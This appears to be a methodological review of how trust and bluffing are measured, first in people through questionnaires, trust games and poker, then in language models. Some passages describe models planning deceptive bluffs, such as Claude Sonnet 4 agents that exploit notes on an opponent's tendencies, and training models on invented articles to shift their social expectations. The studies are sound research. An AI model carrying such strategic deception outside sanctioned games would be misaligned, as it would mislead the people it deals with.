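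Paying people made little difference to how strongly their traits correlated with cooperation. Thielmann and colleagues could compare real and imaginary stakes for 28 traits, and the correlations differed significantly for only three: Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. These had stronger negative correlations with cooperation when the money was imaginary. For most traits, then, imaginary money is not a good explanation for weak agreement between games and questionnaires.

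### Machiavellianism and bluffing

Far less research compares questionnaires with poker. Palomäki, Yan and Laakasuo (2016), in *Machiavelli as a poker mate*, studied 490 people from online poker forums, 424 of them men. The players filled in a 16-item scale of Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate and distrust others and to seek control and status. They then watched four animated hands of no-limit hold'em, each of which stopped after the river card with one opponent left and about $300 in the pot. In one hand, the player held the six and seven of clubs and had missed both a straight and a flush. In each hand, the player had to check or choose an amount to bet. Players who bet then said whether they were bluffing, and a bet counted as a bluff only if the player said it was one.

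The players bluffed in 45% of these decisions. More Machiavellian players did not bluff significantly more often (the reported statistics imply a correlation of only about 0.04), but they made larger bluffs. Among the 452 players who bluffed at least once, the average bluff was $202, and each extra point on the seven-point scale went with an extra $11, a correlation of about 0.14. This link weakened but remained significant after Palomäki and colleagues adjusted for age, gender, education and income.

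The four parts of the scale differed in what they predicted. Players who liked being in control bluffed more often, by 2.8 percentage points for each point on the scale (458 players). Players who distrusted others made larger bluffs, by $7 for each point (420 players). The desire for status predicted neither the frequency nor the size of bluffs, and neither did amorality, which included items such as being "willing to be unethical" to succeed. Amorality is the part closest to a willingness to deceive people for gain, so its failure to predict bluffing is a problem for using bluffs as a proxy for dishonesty. Gender mattered more than any of the four parts. Women's bluffing rate was about 22 percentage points lower than men's, though the sample included only 35 women.

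The effect of desire for control is small but could matter in play. Suppose, as Palomäki and colleagues do, that a player holds a winning hand half the time and always bets it. Based on the average bluffing frequency of 45%, about 28% of bets would be bluffs for a player who scored 2 out of 7 on desire for control, and about 33% for one who scored 6. The equilibrium share for this pot and bet size is about 29%. The paper gives higher figures, 34% and 38%, but they imply that the average player bluffed in 57% of hands, not 45%.

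Among inexperienced players, those who liked control made larger bluffs, but experienced players showed no such pattern, possibly because they choose bet sizes by strategy, which leaves less room for personality. The players had no money at stake. Since Machiavellianism had stronger links with behaviour in economic games when the money was imaginary, its link with bluffing might be even weaker in poker played for real money.

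### Why the agreement is weak

Other behavioral tasks also correlate weakly with questionnaires. Dang, King and Inzlicht (2020), in *Why Are Self-Report and Behavioral Measures Weakly Correlated?*, report average correlations between 0 and 0.20 for self-control, emotional intelligence, empathy, risk preference and creativity. They attribute the weak correlations partly to unreliable tasks and partly to real differences between what tasks and questionnaires measure.

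A task can be unreliable because each person makes too few decisions. In the poker study, each of the 490 players made only four. If they had all had the same 45% chance of bluffing in every hand, luck alone would have given their bluffing frequencies a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 0.25. The actual figure was 0.23. Some real differences between players must have existed, since men and women differed, and luck would produce less spread if some hands were more tempting to bluff than others. But much of the variation was probably noise that no questionnaire could predict.

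A task can also be unreliable because people behave too much alike. Dang and colleagues cite the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of printed words. Nearly everyone is slower when the word "green" appears in red, so the task demonstrates the effect very well but is poor for ranking people by self-control. The Harvard trust game had a similar problem. Because 71% of senders transferred $15, their answers to a question about trust could not correspond to any difference in the amount they sent.

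Unreliability can't fully explain the weak correlations between games and questionnaires. Thielmann and colleagues cite research in which people's behaviour correlated at about 0.70 to 0.80 when they played the same game again later. Unreliability limits how strongly a measure can correlate with anything else, but at that level the limit is mild. The raw correlation for honesty-humility was 0.17, and adjusting for unreliability raised it only to 0.20. If that adjustment covered only the questionnaires, also adjusting for a reliability of 0.70 in the games would raise it to about 0.24.

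The situations also differ, because people answering a questionnaire sum up their conduct with friends, colleagues and strangers over many years, while a game puts them in one unusual situation with fixed rules. This may be why the Harvard questions about strangers predicted transfers to strangers and broader questions did not. Even results from different games correlate only moderately, typically at about 0.40 according to Thielmann and colleagues.

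That figure suggests how well a questionnaire could do at best. Suppose every game reflects the same general disposition to cooperate, to the same degree, along with influences peculiar to that game. If two games correlate at 0.40, each must correlate with the disposition itself at

$$\sqrt{0.40} \approx 0.63$$

A perfect questionnaire about that disposition would therefore correlate at 0.63 with a single game. Real questionnaires correlate much less, so the peculiarities of games explain only part of the weak correlation. The true ceiling may be below 0.63, however, because people's behavior could correlate across games for other reasons, such as some people being more eager to look generous in front of an experimenter.

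Tasks can also measure what people are able to do, while questionnaires measure what they usually do. Dang and colleagues describe research in which people with Machiavellian, narcissistic or psychopathic traits did no worse than others on reliable tests of empathy but rated themselves much lower on it. Apparently they could empathise but tended not to. The same distinction applies to poker, where even scrupulous players bluff to win, but less to the trust game, which has no correct answer.

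Correlations could be larger across language models than across people. A researcher can run the same game hundreds of times with each model, which removes much of the noise, and models from different companies may differ more than students at one university do. Still, decades of human studies have found correlations between 0.1 and 0.3, so a correlation of 0.8 between models' questionnaire answers and their transfers would be a reason to check for a shared influence, such as similar wording in the two prompts.

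### Whether weak agreement is a problem

A questionnaire and a task can both be good measures even if they correlate weakly. Dang and colleagues argue that when both are reliable, each may improve predictions of real-life behavior because they capture different things. The standard trust question, for example, may carry useful information even if it does little to predict how a particular student will divide $15. Glaeser and colleagues cite research in which countries with more trusting survey answers had faster economic growth.

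If trust games and questionnaires are good at capturing different things, researchers shouldn't treat them as interchangeable measures of "trust". Psychologists call it the jingle fallacy to assume that two measures capture the same construct because they share a name. A generous transfer in a trust game would then be weak evidence that someone is trusting in the questionnaire's sense, and the two measures would still lack convergent validity. To find out which is more useful, researchers would need a third kind of evidence, such as whether people repay loans or keep promises.

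Even an unreliable task can be useful for studying changes within one person. Dang and colleagues describe a study in which people repeatedly took a short test of self-control during daily life. Changes in a person's score predicted whether they would snack in the next hour, although differences between people's scores did not predict who snacked more. A bluffing test that is too noisy to rank players could still show, with enough hands, whether the same player bluffs more after a change in the instructions.

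## Trust-game experiments with language models

With a neutral prompt, several language models send about half their money in the trust game, much as people do. They are less like people in how they repay transfers and react to a partner's earlier choices. Changing one word in the prompt switches some models between sending most of their money and sending none.

### Personas and stated reasoning

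Many later studies build on 2024 experiments by Xie and colleagues, who tested GPT-4, several versions of GPT-3.5, and open models from the Llama 2 and Vicuna families, all long out of date. Each model played 53 characters written by GPT-4 and had to state the character's beliefs, desires and intentions before saying how much money to give.

Xie and colleagues counted a transfer as trust if it was above zero, within the $10 limit and consistent with the model's written reasoning. They added the third condition because a model could send positive sums at random. In their examples, a GPT-4 character who believed in "the goodness of humanity" sent $10, while an analyst who knew nothing about the other player sent $5. *The AI in the Mirror* (2025), a study of a different cooperation game, argues, however, that written reasoning is not a reliable explanation of a model's choice. Changing the rules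 and seeing whether the sums change gives better evidence against random play.

GPT-4's choices changed with the rules, but two control games give conflicting evidence about its trust. The earlier comparison with the dictator game suggests that the prospect of repayment affected GPT-4's choices far less than it affects people's. Xie and colleagues also let it choose between a fixed sum and a 46% chance of a better outcome. When the outcome depended on another player, 72% of GPT-4's characters took the chance, compared with 21% when it depended on a gamble. In research on people, the figures were 54% and 29%. By this measure, GPT-4's preference for relying on a person rather than on luck was about twice as strong as people's. GPT-4 may have chosen whichever option sounded kinder, since giving money away and trusting someone both sound better than gambling.

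In the repeated game, Xie and colleagues looked for three patterns they had seen in people: receivers return more than the sender transferred, the share returned stays steady, and the amounts don't change sharply from round to round. Of 16 pairs of GPT-4 characters, 88% showed the first pattern, 88% the second and all of them the third. For GPT-3.5 the figures were 63%, 56% and 44%. This is a weak test of social behaviour, because a sender who transferred $5 every round and a receiver who always returned $7.50 would pass it without reacting to each other.

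GPT-4 also sent $0.55 more than usual to a player described as a woman and $0.21 less to one described as a man. Most models sent less when told in the prompt that they must not trust the other player, but only a few, including GPT-4, also sent more when told that they needed to.

### Chatbots with and without personas

Detailed characters make it hard to tell what a model would do by default. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (Ou, Eikmans and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots given no persona with chatbots simply told to play as a selfish or an unselfish person. The study used the public websites of ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard (now Gemini) between November 2023 and January 2024. Both players started with 12 points, and the sender could transfer 0, 4, 8 or 12. Each chatbot played 600 to 700 one-shot games per persona, and 330 to 500 games in each of two repeated versions.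 One version lasted six rounds, and the other could end early because a die was rolled after each round and a six stopped the game.

The human data came from 82 women in an earlier experiment. To compare them with the personas, Ou and colleagues classed about 30% of the women as selfish and another 30% as unselfish, based on how much they gave away in a separate dictator game. The table gives approximate results for the one-shot game.

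| Player | Sent, no persona | Sent, selfish | Sent, unselfish | Returned, no persona | Returned, selfish | Returned, unselfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4 | 50% | 23% | 73% | 32% | 7% | 50% |
| Claude | 50% | 20% | 87% | 23% | 0% | 38% |
| Bard | 50% | 49% | 66% | 27% | 17% | 37% |
| People | 50% | 49% | 66% | 17% | 18% | 20% |

The returns look low because they are shares of everything the receiver holds, including the original 12 points. A sender breaks even if the receiver returns 17% after a transfer of 4 points, 22% after 8 and 25% after 12. Most senders would therefore lose points at the human average of 17%, while any sender would profit at ChatGPT-4's 32%.

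Selfish and unselfish people returned almost the same share, but the chatbots' returns varied greatly with the persona, and Claude's ranged from 0% to 38%. A model told to be selfish seems to take the word literally, while people who are selfish in one game are often fairly ordinary in another. Across all the games, changing the persona moved the results 2 to 2.5 times as much as changing the chatbot. Personas may also explain why GPT-4 looked so trusting in the earlier study. The 53 characters it played there sent a median of 70%, compared with about half here, although the two set-ups differed in other ways.

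The chatbots' behaviour was less stable across versions of the game. When given a selfish persona, Claude sent 20% in the one-shot game, 66% in the first round of the six-round game and 18% when a die roll could end play early. People sent about 14 percentage points more after their partner returned an extra 10. The chatbots with no persona barely reacted, and Claude sent about 2 points less in the six-round game.

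That comparison is somewhat unfair to the chatbots, because each request had a chatbot fill in the results for both roles, which is a different task from responding to a partner. Each request also covered 30 one-shot games or five repeated ones, so the 600 to 700 one-shot games came from only about 20 requests and were not independent of one another.

### How the goal in the prompt changes play

In *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT*, Li, Sedoc and Sundararajan (2025) had models play the sender for ten rounds against a program that always returned 0%, 50% or 100% of the tripled sum. The prompt described the model as a "helpful", "profit-maximizing" or "risk-seeking" assistant, and stated the number of rounds remaining and the average amount the receiver had returned.

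Li and colleagues report each model's profit as a share of the most it could have made. Since profit depends only on the total sent, these shares also give the approximate average transfer per round:

| Model | Profit-maximizing: receiver returns 0% / 50% / 100% | Helpful: receiver returns 0% / 50% / 100% |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | $0.7 / $7.0 / $6.3 | $0.8 / $9.1 / $8.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $0.6 / $4.9 / $5.5 | $1.0 / $5.5 / $6.1 |
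| o1-mini | $0 / $0 / $0 | $0.4 / $6.7 / $6.9 |
| o3-mini | $0 / $0 / $1.0 | $0.8 / $9.4 / $9.4 |

Li and colleagues describe a collapse of trust in o1-mini and o3-mini, which were newer than GPT-4o-mini. They argue that DeepSeek-R1 did better because it could plan ahead and reason about the receiver. But the collapse happened only with the profit-maximizing prompt. When prompted to act as a "helpful" assistant, o3-mini sent nearly everything to receivers who paid it back and almost nothing to the one who didn't, so it could learn from a partner's record. When prompted to act as a "risk-seeking" assistant, it sent the full $10 every round, even to a receiver that never returned anything.

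The models' written reasoning suggests how the word "profit-maximizing" had this effect. Both OpenAI models treated the game as one-shot and concluded that a selfish receiver would keep everything. They sent nothing, got nothing back, and in later rounds took this as a reason to keep sending nothing, so they couldn't find out whether the receiver was generous.

The prompt may have encouraged the mistake. Its opening, which followed the 1995 instructions, described the model as "randomly matched" with a stranger. The statement that the receiver would be the same in every round came later. Some of DeepSeek-R1's transcripts also raise the question of whether it faced a new person each time. When Li and colleagues removed the number of rounds, the average returned or the statement that the receiver was the same, o1-mini's play hardly changed, but they did not remove the opening about random matching.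 Sending nothing is also the equilibrium for selfish players who know which round is last. It was a poor strategy here only because the receiver was a program that could not play selfishly.

### Eliciting a whole distribution

A single answer shows little about the range of behaviour a model expects. Yan and colleagues therefore adapted a method from research on human learning that feeds a model's answers back to it as new examples. The aim is to recover the model's prior, meaning its expectations about return ratios before it sees any evidence. The procedure has four steps:

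1. The researchers pick a starting return ratio, such as 0.9.
2. A program invents five past exchanges. The transfers are always $1, $3, $5, $7 and $9, which triple to a total of $75, and each of those dollars has a 90% chance of going back to the sender.
3. The model, which the prompt tells to imagine being a behavioural economist, sees the five exchanges and predicts what fraction of 100 tokens a new receiver would return.
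4. The program takes this prediction as the new return ratio and invents five more exchanges. The model sees only the new ones and predicts again.

The predictions drift towards the model's prior because each one mixes the prior with the latest evidence. Suppose a model's prior matches the human data that Yan and colleagues used, with an average return ratio of 0.372 and a standard deviation of 0.114. In their mathematical model, such a prior carries as much weight as having already seen about $17. If receivers in the five exchanges returned a share $s$, the next prediction is

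$$\frac{17 \times 0.372 + 75s}{17 + 75}$$

Starting from 0.9, the predictions would average about 0.80 after one step, 0.72 after two and 0.38 after twenty. By then the starting point has almost no influence, and the remaining variation comes from the prior and the random returns.

Yan and colleagues tested 20 models between November 2025 and January 2026. For each model, they ran 30 chains of 30 steps from each of nine starting ratios, for a total of 270 chains. Most chains settled within 20 steps. GPT-4.1's distribution was closest to the human one. GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast predicted lower returns than people give. Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B had distributions with two peaks, as though they were predicting the behavior of two kinds of receiver.

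Asking once would have missed those two peaks, and the answer would have depended mostly on the examples, which carry 75/92 of the weight in the calculation above. Repeating the same question many times doesn't remove this dependence, because the same examples would bias every answer.

In theory, the method's predictions reproduce the prior only if each one is a random draw from the model's updated beliefs. If the model outputs its best estimate instead, the predictions settle around the right average but vary too little. In the example above, their standard deviation would be about 0.08 instead of 0.11.

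Whether this measures trustworthiness is also debatable, because the model predicts what someone else will return, not what it would return itself. To address this, Yan and colleagues compared GPT-4.1's prior with its own returns as a receiver. The prior correlated with those returns only barely more strongly than predictions from the human data did (0.823 against 0.817), so knowing GPT-4.1's prior added little to knowing how people usually behave.

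### Differences within and between developers

The studies so far compared few developers and few kinds of game, but *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Sixteen mostly cheaper models played one another and a set of fixed strategies, with five trials for each pairing in each game. The other nine, which were more expensive, played only the fixed strategies, with one trial each. The prompts used no personas and labelled the options with random letters instead of words like "cooperate".

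Three of the games concerned trust: the standard trust game, a ten-round version, and a game in which an employer sets a wage and a worker chooses how hard to work. Affonso reports a trust index from 0 to 1 and a cooperation rate based on ten other games, four of them versions of the prisoner's dilemma.

| Developer | Models | Average trust index | Cooperation rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6 | 0.57 | 39–72% |
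| OpenAI | 8 | 0.40 | 2–54% |
| Google | 6 | 0.44 | 8–57% |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 0.41 | 31–37% |
| Meta | 1 | 0.59 | 20% |
| Mistral | 1 | 0.50 | 38% |
| Alibaba | 1 | 0.45 | 49% |

Anthropic's four larger models all cooperated at rates between 69% and 72%, the most stable result within a developer. Its two small Haiku models cooperated at rates of only 39% to 40%. Some of that gap may come from their opponents, because the Haiku models also played other language models, many of which defected. Opponents cooperated in about 72% of the rounds before Claude Opus 4.6's decisions but only 50% of those before Claude Haiku 4.5's. If Haiku's opponents had cooperated as often as Opus's, and Haiku had reacted in its usual way, the gap between the two models would have shrunk from about 32 percentage points to 17. This calculation probably overcorrects, since some opponents defected only because Haiku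 had defected first.

OpenAI's models varied much more. Cooperation fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 39% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6% for GPT-5 Mini, but the larger GPT-5.4 reached 48%. GPT-5 Mini defected in 94% of cases, less than twice as often as GPT-4o Mini at 50%, so the figures do not support Affonso's warning that a company upgrading from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would get a model that "defects 33 times more frequently". The factor of 33 comes from comparing the cooperation rates of GPT-4o Mini and the smaller GPT-5 Nano, which cooperated 1.5% of the time.

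Cooperation among Google's models rose from 8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% for Gemini 3 Flash, then fell to 36% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Affonso concludes that a model's developer predicts cooperation and trust better than its size or generation does. For cooperation, this is convincing mainly for Anthropic, because OpenAI's models range from 2% to 54%, which covers nearly the whole 8% to 57% range of the five remaining developers.

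Models with similar overall cooperation rates also sometimes behaved differently in the last round, when defecting no longer risks retaliation. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54% of the time in round nine and never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in round ten, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped to 32%, though it comes from the same developer and had nearly the same overall rate.

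The correlation between trust and cooperation depends heavily on one model, Meta's Llama 3.3. It had a higher trust index than any other developer's average, but it cooperated in only 20% of cases, and did so more often after an opponent defected than after an opponent cooperated. Across the seven developers' averages, Spearman's coefficient for trust and cooperation is about 0.2 with Llama 3.3 and about 0.9 without it.

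### Training a model to expect the worst of people

Affonso attributes the differences between developers' models to training, but comparing finished models can't show which part of training matters. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) changed one part directly by training copies of Qwen3-32B on different sets of invented articles and reports. The sets described the same uses of AI, but most users wanted to help others in one set and to exploit them in another.

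Copies trained on the exploitative descriptions sent less to strangers than copies trained on the helpful ones. The gap widened when the prompt described ten past exchanges in which the receiver had returned little, with the helpful-description copies sending $4.3 and the exploitative-description copies $0.08. When a random device with the same record decided the return, the exploitative-description copies sent $7.19. Their caution was therefore about people rather than losing money, which is some evidence that transfers can measure trust. A second model, OLMo 3.1, also sent more to the device than to the person after this training, but the difference was smaller ($3.5 against $1.5).

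Other results fit that reading less well. When no record was given, both sets of copies sent more than the original Qwen model, even the set that had learned to expect exploitation. When a chatbot user had a record of generous returns, both sets expected about $15 back from a $10 transfer, but the exploitative-description copies sent only $3.7 while the others sent about $8.6. The amount a model sends therefore depends on more than the return it expects.

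### Wording and repeated runs

A measure of trust should not change much when the same game is worded differently. Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, tested this in seven economic games, including the trust game. They wrote many versions of each game with identical payoffs and fitted a simple statistical model to predict a language model's choices from the payoffs alone. They then compared its accuracy on a new version with the accuracy of a statistical model fitted directly to that version.

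Dong and colleagues tested GPT-4.1-nano, Gemma 3 12B, two Llama 3.1 models and DeepSeek-R1, and found that patterns learned from some wordings often predicted choices less well under another wording. Asking the models to reason step by step helped on average but not in every case, and DeepSeek-R1 was more consistent than the others. Random option labels, like those Affonso used, remove one source of this problem but not the effect of the story around the game. Affonso planned tests with different stories and goals but did not run them at scale.

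Running one prompt hundreds of times can hide this sensitivity, because the answers often vary little. In the one-shot games of Ou and colleagues, people's choices had twice the standard deviation of each chatbot's. Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025) note in *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* that each model in effect acts like a single participant. Six hundred runs can estimate that participant's average precisely, but they are not equivalent to a sample of 600 people.

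Personas add variety, but the researcher chooses what kind. Some studies deliberately reduce variety. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025) compares agents' stated beliefs with the sums they send. It uses settings that make the model give almost the same answer every time, so that others can replicate its results.

### Textbook games

The trust game probably appears many times in models' training data. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, argues that in well-known games a model retrieves the published solution instead of working out what to do. On this view, the model's choices should match the textbook solution, while people depart from it because they can't do all the reasoning it requires.

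In its simple form, this prediction fails for the trust game, because the textbook solution is to send nothing and most models send something. But the models' training data also includes accounts of how people play. One DeepSeek-R1 transcript from Li and colleagues contains the statement that "in trust game experiments, senders often send about half", an estimate that receivers return a third to a half of the tripled sum, and a decision to send $10. When o1-mini sent nothing, it matched the textbook solution. Familiarity with the literature could therefore explain both high and low transfers, depending on which part of it the prompt elicits. It could also explain why GPT-4.1's expected return ratios were so close to published human averages.

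Teo proposes several tests, including whether results hold under paraphrasing. Cera Palatsi and colleagues changed the payoffs. They gave three small open models, without personas, 121 two-player games from an earlier experiment with more than 500 people. Llama 3.1 8B cooperated in 40% of cases, compared with 48% for people, and its pattern across the games was similar to theirs. Few of these exact payoffs are likely to appear in textbooks, so simple recall is a poor explanation for the match.

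However, the match depended heavily on how the researchers collected the answers. When they asked Llama for just its choice, it cooperated almost at random. It reproduced the human pattern only after they guided its reasoning step by step and used a second model to discard illogical answers. Because they already had the human results, they could have settled on a procedure that happened to reproduce them. They also registered predictions for games that nobody had yet played, which would be a fairer test once people play them. None of the 121 games was a trust game, so the study doesn't show whether the match extends to transfers and returns.

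### Imaginary money

A model that sends $10 loses nothing, so its transfer may only show which answer it rates as good. Using imaginary money made little difference to how most personality traits related to people's play, but this finding may not apply to models. People who imagine losing $10 know what it is like to lose money, and it is unclear whether anything similar is true of a model. Ou and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Johnson and Obradovich in which models responded to real incentives in a trust game, so experiments with actual consequences are possible.

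The size of the budget can affect the results of a trust game, even when the money is imaginary. *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models* (2025) used 36 investment-game prompts to test whether building rapport between models made them invest more in each other. With larger budgets, DeepSeek invested significantly less after building rapport than without it. A result from the usual $10 game might therefore not hold for larger sums. The study recommends moving beyond games designed around the limits of human experiments and examining more significant economic cooperation between AI agents.

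## Poker play and the measurement of bluffing in language models

Language models differ in how they play poker, and some of these differences have appeared in several studies. Differences in bluffing are much less certain, because the most detailed bluffing score so far is based on very few bluffs and rewards some things that have little to do with deception.

### From a hand log to a bluffing score

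In June 2026, Singla and colleagues ran 50 poker tournaments of 20 hands each. The players were Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V3.1, Qwen3-max, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2. Each model started every tournament with $1,000, and the blinds rose every five hands, from $5 and $10 to $50 and $100. The researchers logged 9,115 actions and asked the models for two or three sentences of private reasoning with each one.

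The bluffing score comes from this log in four steps:

1. At each decision, a program estimates the player's equity by dealing the remaining cards at random 1,000 times.
2. The program marks bets and raises after the flop with equity below 0.35 as bluff attempts.
3. Another language model, the judge, reads the player's reasoning and decides whether the player knew its hand was weak.
4. A formula combines the results into a score from 0 to 1:

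$$0.40\,S + 0.25\,I + 0.20\,T + 0.15\,\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{0.5\,c}{\max(b,\ 0.01)}\right)$$

$S$ is the share of attempts that made every opponent fold, $I$ is the share that the judge considered intentional, and $T$ is the share made on boards (the shared cards) that favour bluffing. The last term uses $b$, the share of bets and raises after the flop that were bluffs, and $c$, the share of calls after the flop made with equity below 0.35.

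Grok 4 had the highest score of the seven models:

| Term | Grok 4's result | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 4 of 6 = 0.667 | 0.40 | 0.267 |
| Intent | 6 of 6 = 1.000 | 0.25 | 0.250 |
| Favourable board | 5 of 6 = 0.833 | 0.20 | 0.167 |
| Weak calls relative to bluffs | 0.5 × 0.105 / 0.055 = 0.955 | 0.15 | 0.143 |
| Total | | | 0.827 |

### What the score rewards

The success term has the largest weight, but it depends on the opponents as much as on the bluffer. An opponent who plays well should fold to a pot-sized bluff about half the time. If a player's bluffs succeed much more often than that, its opponents are probably folding too much, so the player may be bluffing too little.

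The term for favourable boards carries almost no information. A board counts as favourable if it contains an ace, king or queen, a pair, or three cards of one suit, or if every card is a nine or lower. About 83% of random flops meet at least one condition, rising to about 89% of boards on the turn and 95% on the river. A player who bluffed at random would therefore do as well on this term as Grok 4, which made 83% of its bluffs on favourable boards.

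The last term falls when a model bluffs more. If Grok 4 had bluffed twice as often and everything else stayed the same, its score would have dropped by 0.07. A model that never bluffed could still get the full 0.15 points by calling with weak hands, although a call doesn't represent a strong hand and is hard to see as deception.

According to the paper's main text, the bluffing judge comes from a model family with no player in the tournament, but the appendix identifies the judge as GPT-5.4-mini, and GPT-5.4 was playing. Singla and colleagues cite research showing that language models tend to favour text from their own family. A yes-or-no question leaves less room for favouritism than a quality rating would, but an unrelated judge still needs to check GPT-5.4's score.

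Even a neutral judge following the prompt would assess whether the player showed awareness that its hand was weak, which is slightly different from whether it bet to deceive. A player with four hearts might write that it is behind and bet anyway, partly hoping for a fold and partly hoping for a fifth heart. That player knows its hand is weak, but deception is only part of its plan.

The paper describes three hands in detail and gets two of them wrong. It calls Grok 4's play with an ace and an eight a bluff, but Grok 4 had the better hand. In the other, Kimi K2 held the queen and jack of hearts, and the board showed the four, two and six of hearts and the nine of diamonds. Kimi K2 wrote that it had a queen-high flush and bet $180. The paper calls this a hallucination and describes the hand as a draw that still needed another heart, but two hearts in hand and three on the board make a flush.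 The scoring program uses a standard hand evaluator, so these mistakes may affect only the write-up. The log also has no equity figures for the earliest sessions, so the program could not detect any bluffs in them.

### How many hands a bluff rate needs

Six attempts are very few; Singla and colleagues require 20 for full confidence and flag anything lower as low-confidence. With four successes in six attempts, the 95% interval for the true success rate runs from roughly 30% to 90%. That uncertainty alone could put Grok 4's score anywhere between 0.68 and 0.92. Even with 20 attempts, the interval would extend about 20 percentage points either side of a success rate of two thirds, so "full confidence" overstates the precision.

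The bluff rate is uncertain as well. Six attempts at a rate of 5.5% imply about 109 bets, raises and all-ins after the flop, which gives a 95% interval of about 2.5% to 11.5%. The number of opportunities $n$ needed to measure a rate $p$ to within a margin $E$ is

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{E^2}$$

For a rate near 0.3 and a margin of five percentage points, this is

$$n = \frac{3.84 \times 0.3 \times 0.7}{0.05^2} \approx 320$$

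If an opportunity means a bet after the flop, Grok 4 would need about 3,000 hands to reach 320 opportunities at its pace in these tournaments. Comparing two models takes more data. A researcher would need about 360 bets from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 30% and 40%, and about 1,400 from each if the true rates were 30% and 35%.

These figures assume that every bet is independent, which is optimistic. A player who bluffs on the flop often bluffs again on the turn, so two bets in one hand are less informative than two bets in different hands. Notes and memory can also make play in one hand depend on earlier hands. It is safer to calculate the rate separately for each session and see how much it varies.

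Enough data for a precise comparison already exists. In September 2026, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues published complete logs of 900,000 two-player hands between ten models, about 180,000 per model. They dealt every sequence of cards twice, swapping the players' seats and cards the second time, which removes much of the luck from the winnings. At the pace above, each model would have made about 20,000 bets after the flop, enough to measure a rate near 0.3 to within one percentage point. The prompt's instruction to start from optimal play would still affect these rates.

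### Playing styles

Researchers can measure general style with far fewer hands because every hand counts as an observation. The most common measure is the entry rate, the share of hands in which a player voluntarily puts money in the pot before the flop. Three 2026 studies found a Gemini model at the low end and a GPT model at the high end. One of them, *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2026), tested six models at six-player tables.

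| Study | Players per table | Lowest entry rate | Highest entry rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singla and colleagues | up to 7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 14.8% | GPT-5.4, 32.0% |
| Rong and colleagues, self-play | 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, about 18% | GPT-5.4, about 45% |
| Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues | 2 | Gemini 3 Pro, 55.2% | GPT-5.2, 96.4% |

The rates aren't comparable between rows, since players should enter many more hands when they have fewer opponents, but the order of the models is informative. If the six models in the second study were ordered at random, the chance that those two would each be at the same end as in the first study would be one in 30.

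The first study's entry rates contradict each other. An appendix table gives Gemini 3.1 Pro a rate of at least 26% in every seat, which is impossible if its overall rate was 14.8%. The same table shows Gemini 3.1 Pro entering more hands than GPT-5.4 in six of the seven seats. The other two studies suggest that the overall figures are closer to the truth.

Rong and colleagues provide the best evidence that these styles are stable. They ran 30 blocks of 100 hands with six copies of the same model at the table, then another 30 with six different models. Play varied more between models than between blocks. Four models played about the same way at both kinds of table, while GPT-5.4 entered more hands against mixed opponents and Gemini 3.1 Pro entered fewer. The prompt described a research simulation and asked for a legal action, without telling the models to bluff or play optimally.

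However, entry rates are weak evidence of deception. The stable pattern is a willingness to put money at risk, which can have other causes. A player who enters many hands may overvalue weak cards, and one who raises before the flop may have two aces or may be bluffing.

Singla and colleagues also measured aggression as the number of bets and raises per call, which ranged from 0.69 for Kimi K2 to 3.34 for Grok 4. Grok 4 was also the most aggressive model in two-player hands. It re-raised 57% of opening raises, compared with 35% for the next most aggressive model, and it re-raised with its worst hands more often than the Claude models did. Raising with very weak hands is much closer to bluffing than entering many pots. Grok 4's first place in the bluffing score may therefore reflect a real tendency to bluff, even though the score itself is poor evidence for it.

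### Bluffing with and without notes

A player who remembers that an opponent folds too often has a reason to bluff that opponent. *Readable Minds* (Lin and Hou, 2026) examines whether memory leads agents to bluff in this way. Three agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4, played sessions of 100 hands. Each agent started with 10,000 chips, and the blinds were 50 and 100.

Lin and Hou varied memory and poker advice separately. Agents with memory could keep a file of notes between hands, while the others were told not to create or open files. The advice covered odds, position and starting hands. They ran five sessions with each of the four combinations.

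The study distinguishes simple bluffs, which are raises with a weak hand regardless of the opponent, from targeted bluffs, which an agent makes because it expects a particular opponent to fold. The table gives the share of hands that contained at least one.

| Memory | Advice | Hands with a simple bluff | Hands with a targeted bluff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 25.0% | 18.2% |
| Yes | No | 16.4% | 11.6% |
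| No | Yes | 14.0% | 0% |
| No | No | 19.8% | 0% |

Three agents played each hand, and a bluff by any of them counted, so these rates are higher than a single agent's would be. They also have a different denominator from Grok 4's 5.5%, which is a share of bets.

Some of the notes are convincing evidence of planned deception. One agent wrote that "Doyle folds to aggression on the turn", then raised in three consecutive betting rounds with a nine and a six until the opponent folded. Claude Sonnet 4 can choose a bluff to exploit what it believes about a particular opponent, at least when it can take notes.

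The zeros for agents without memory are much weaker evidence. Lin and Hou used the note files to rate how well each agent modelled its opponents, on a scale from 0 to 5, and every session without memory scored 0. But those agents were told not to write notes, so they had almost no way to score higher. They could still see game information in their context window and may have adapted to opponents without recording it. Lin and Hou acknowledge this imbalance and propose adding a group that writes down its reflections but cannot keep them.

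The paper also describes opponent modelling as unprompted, although the agents without advice had instructions to track opponents. Those instructions don't explain the targeted bluffs by agents with both memory and advice, but they weaken the claim that social reasoning emerged from play alone.

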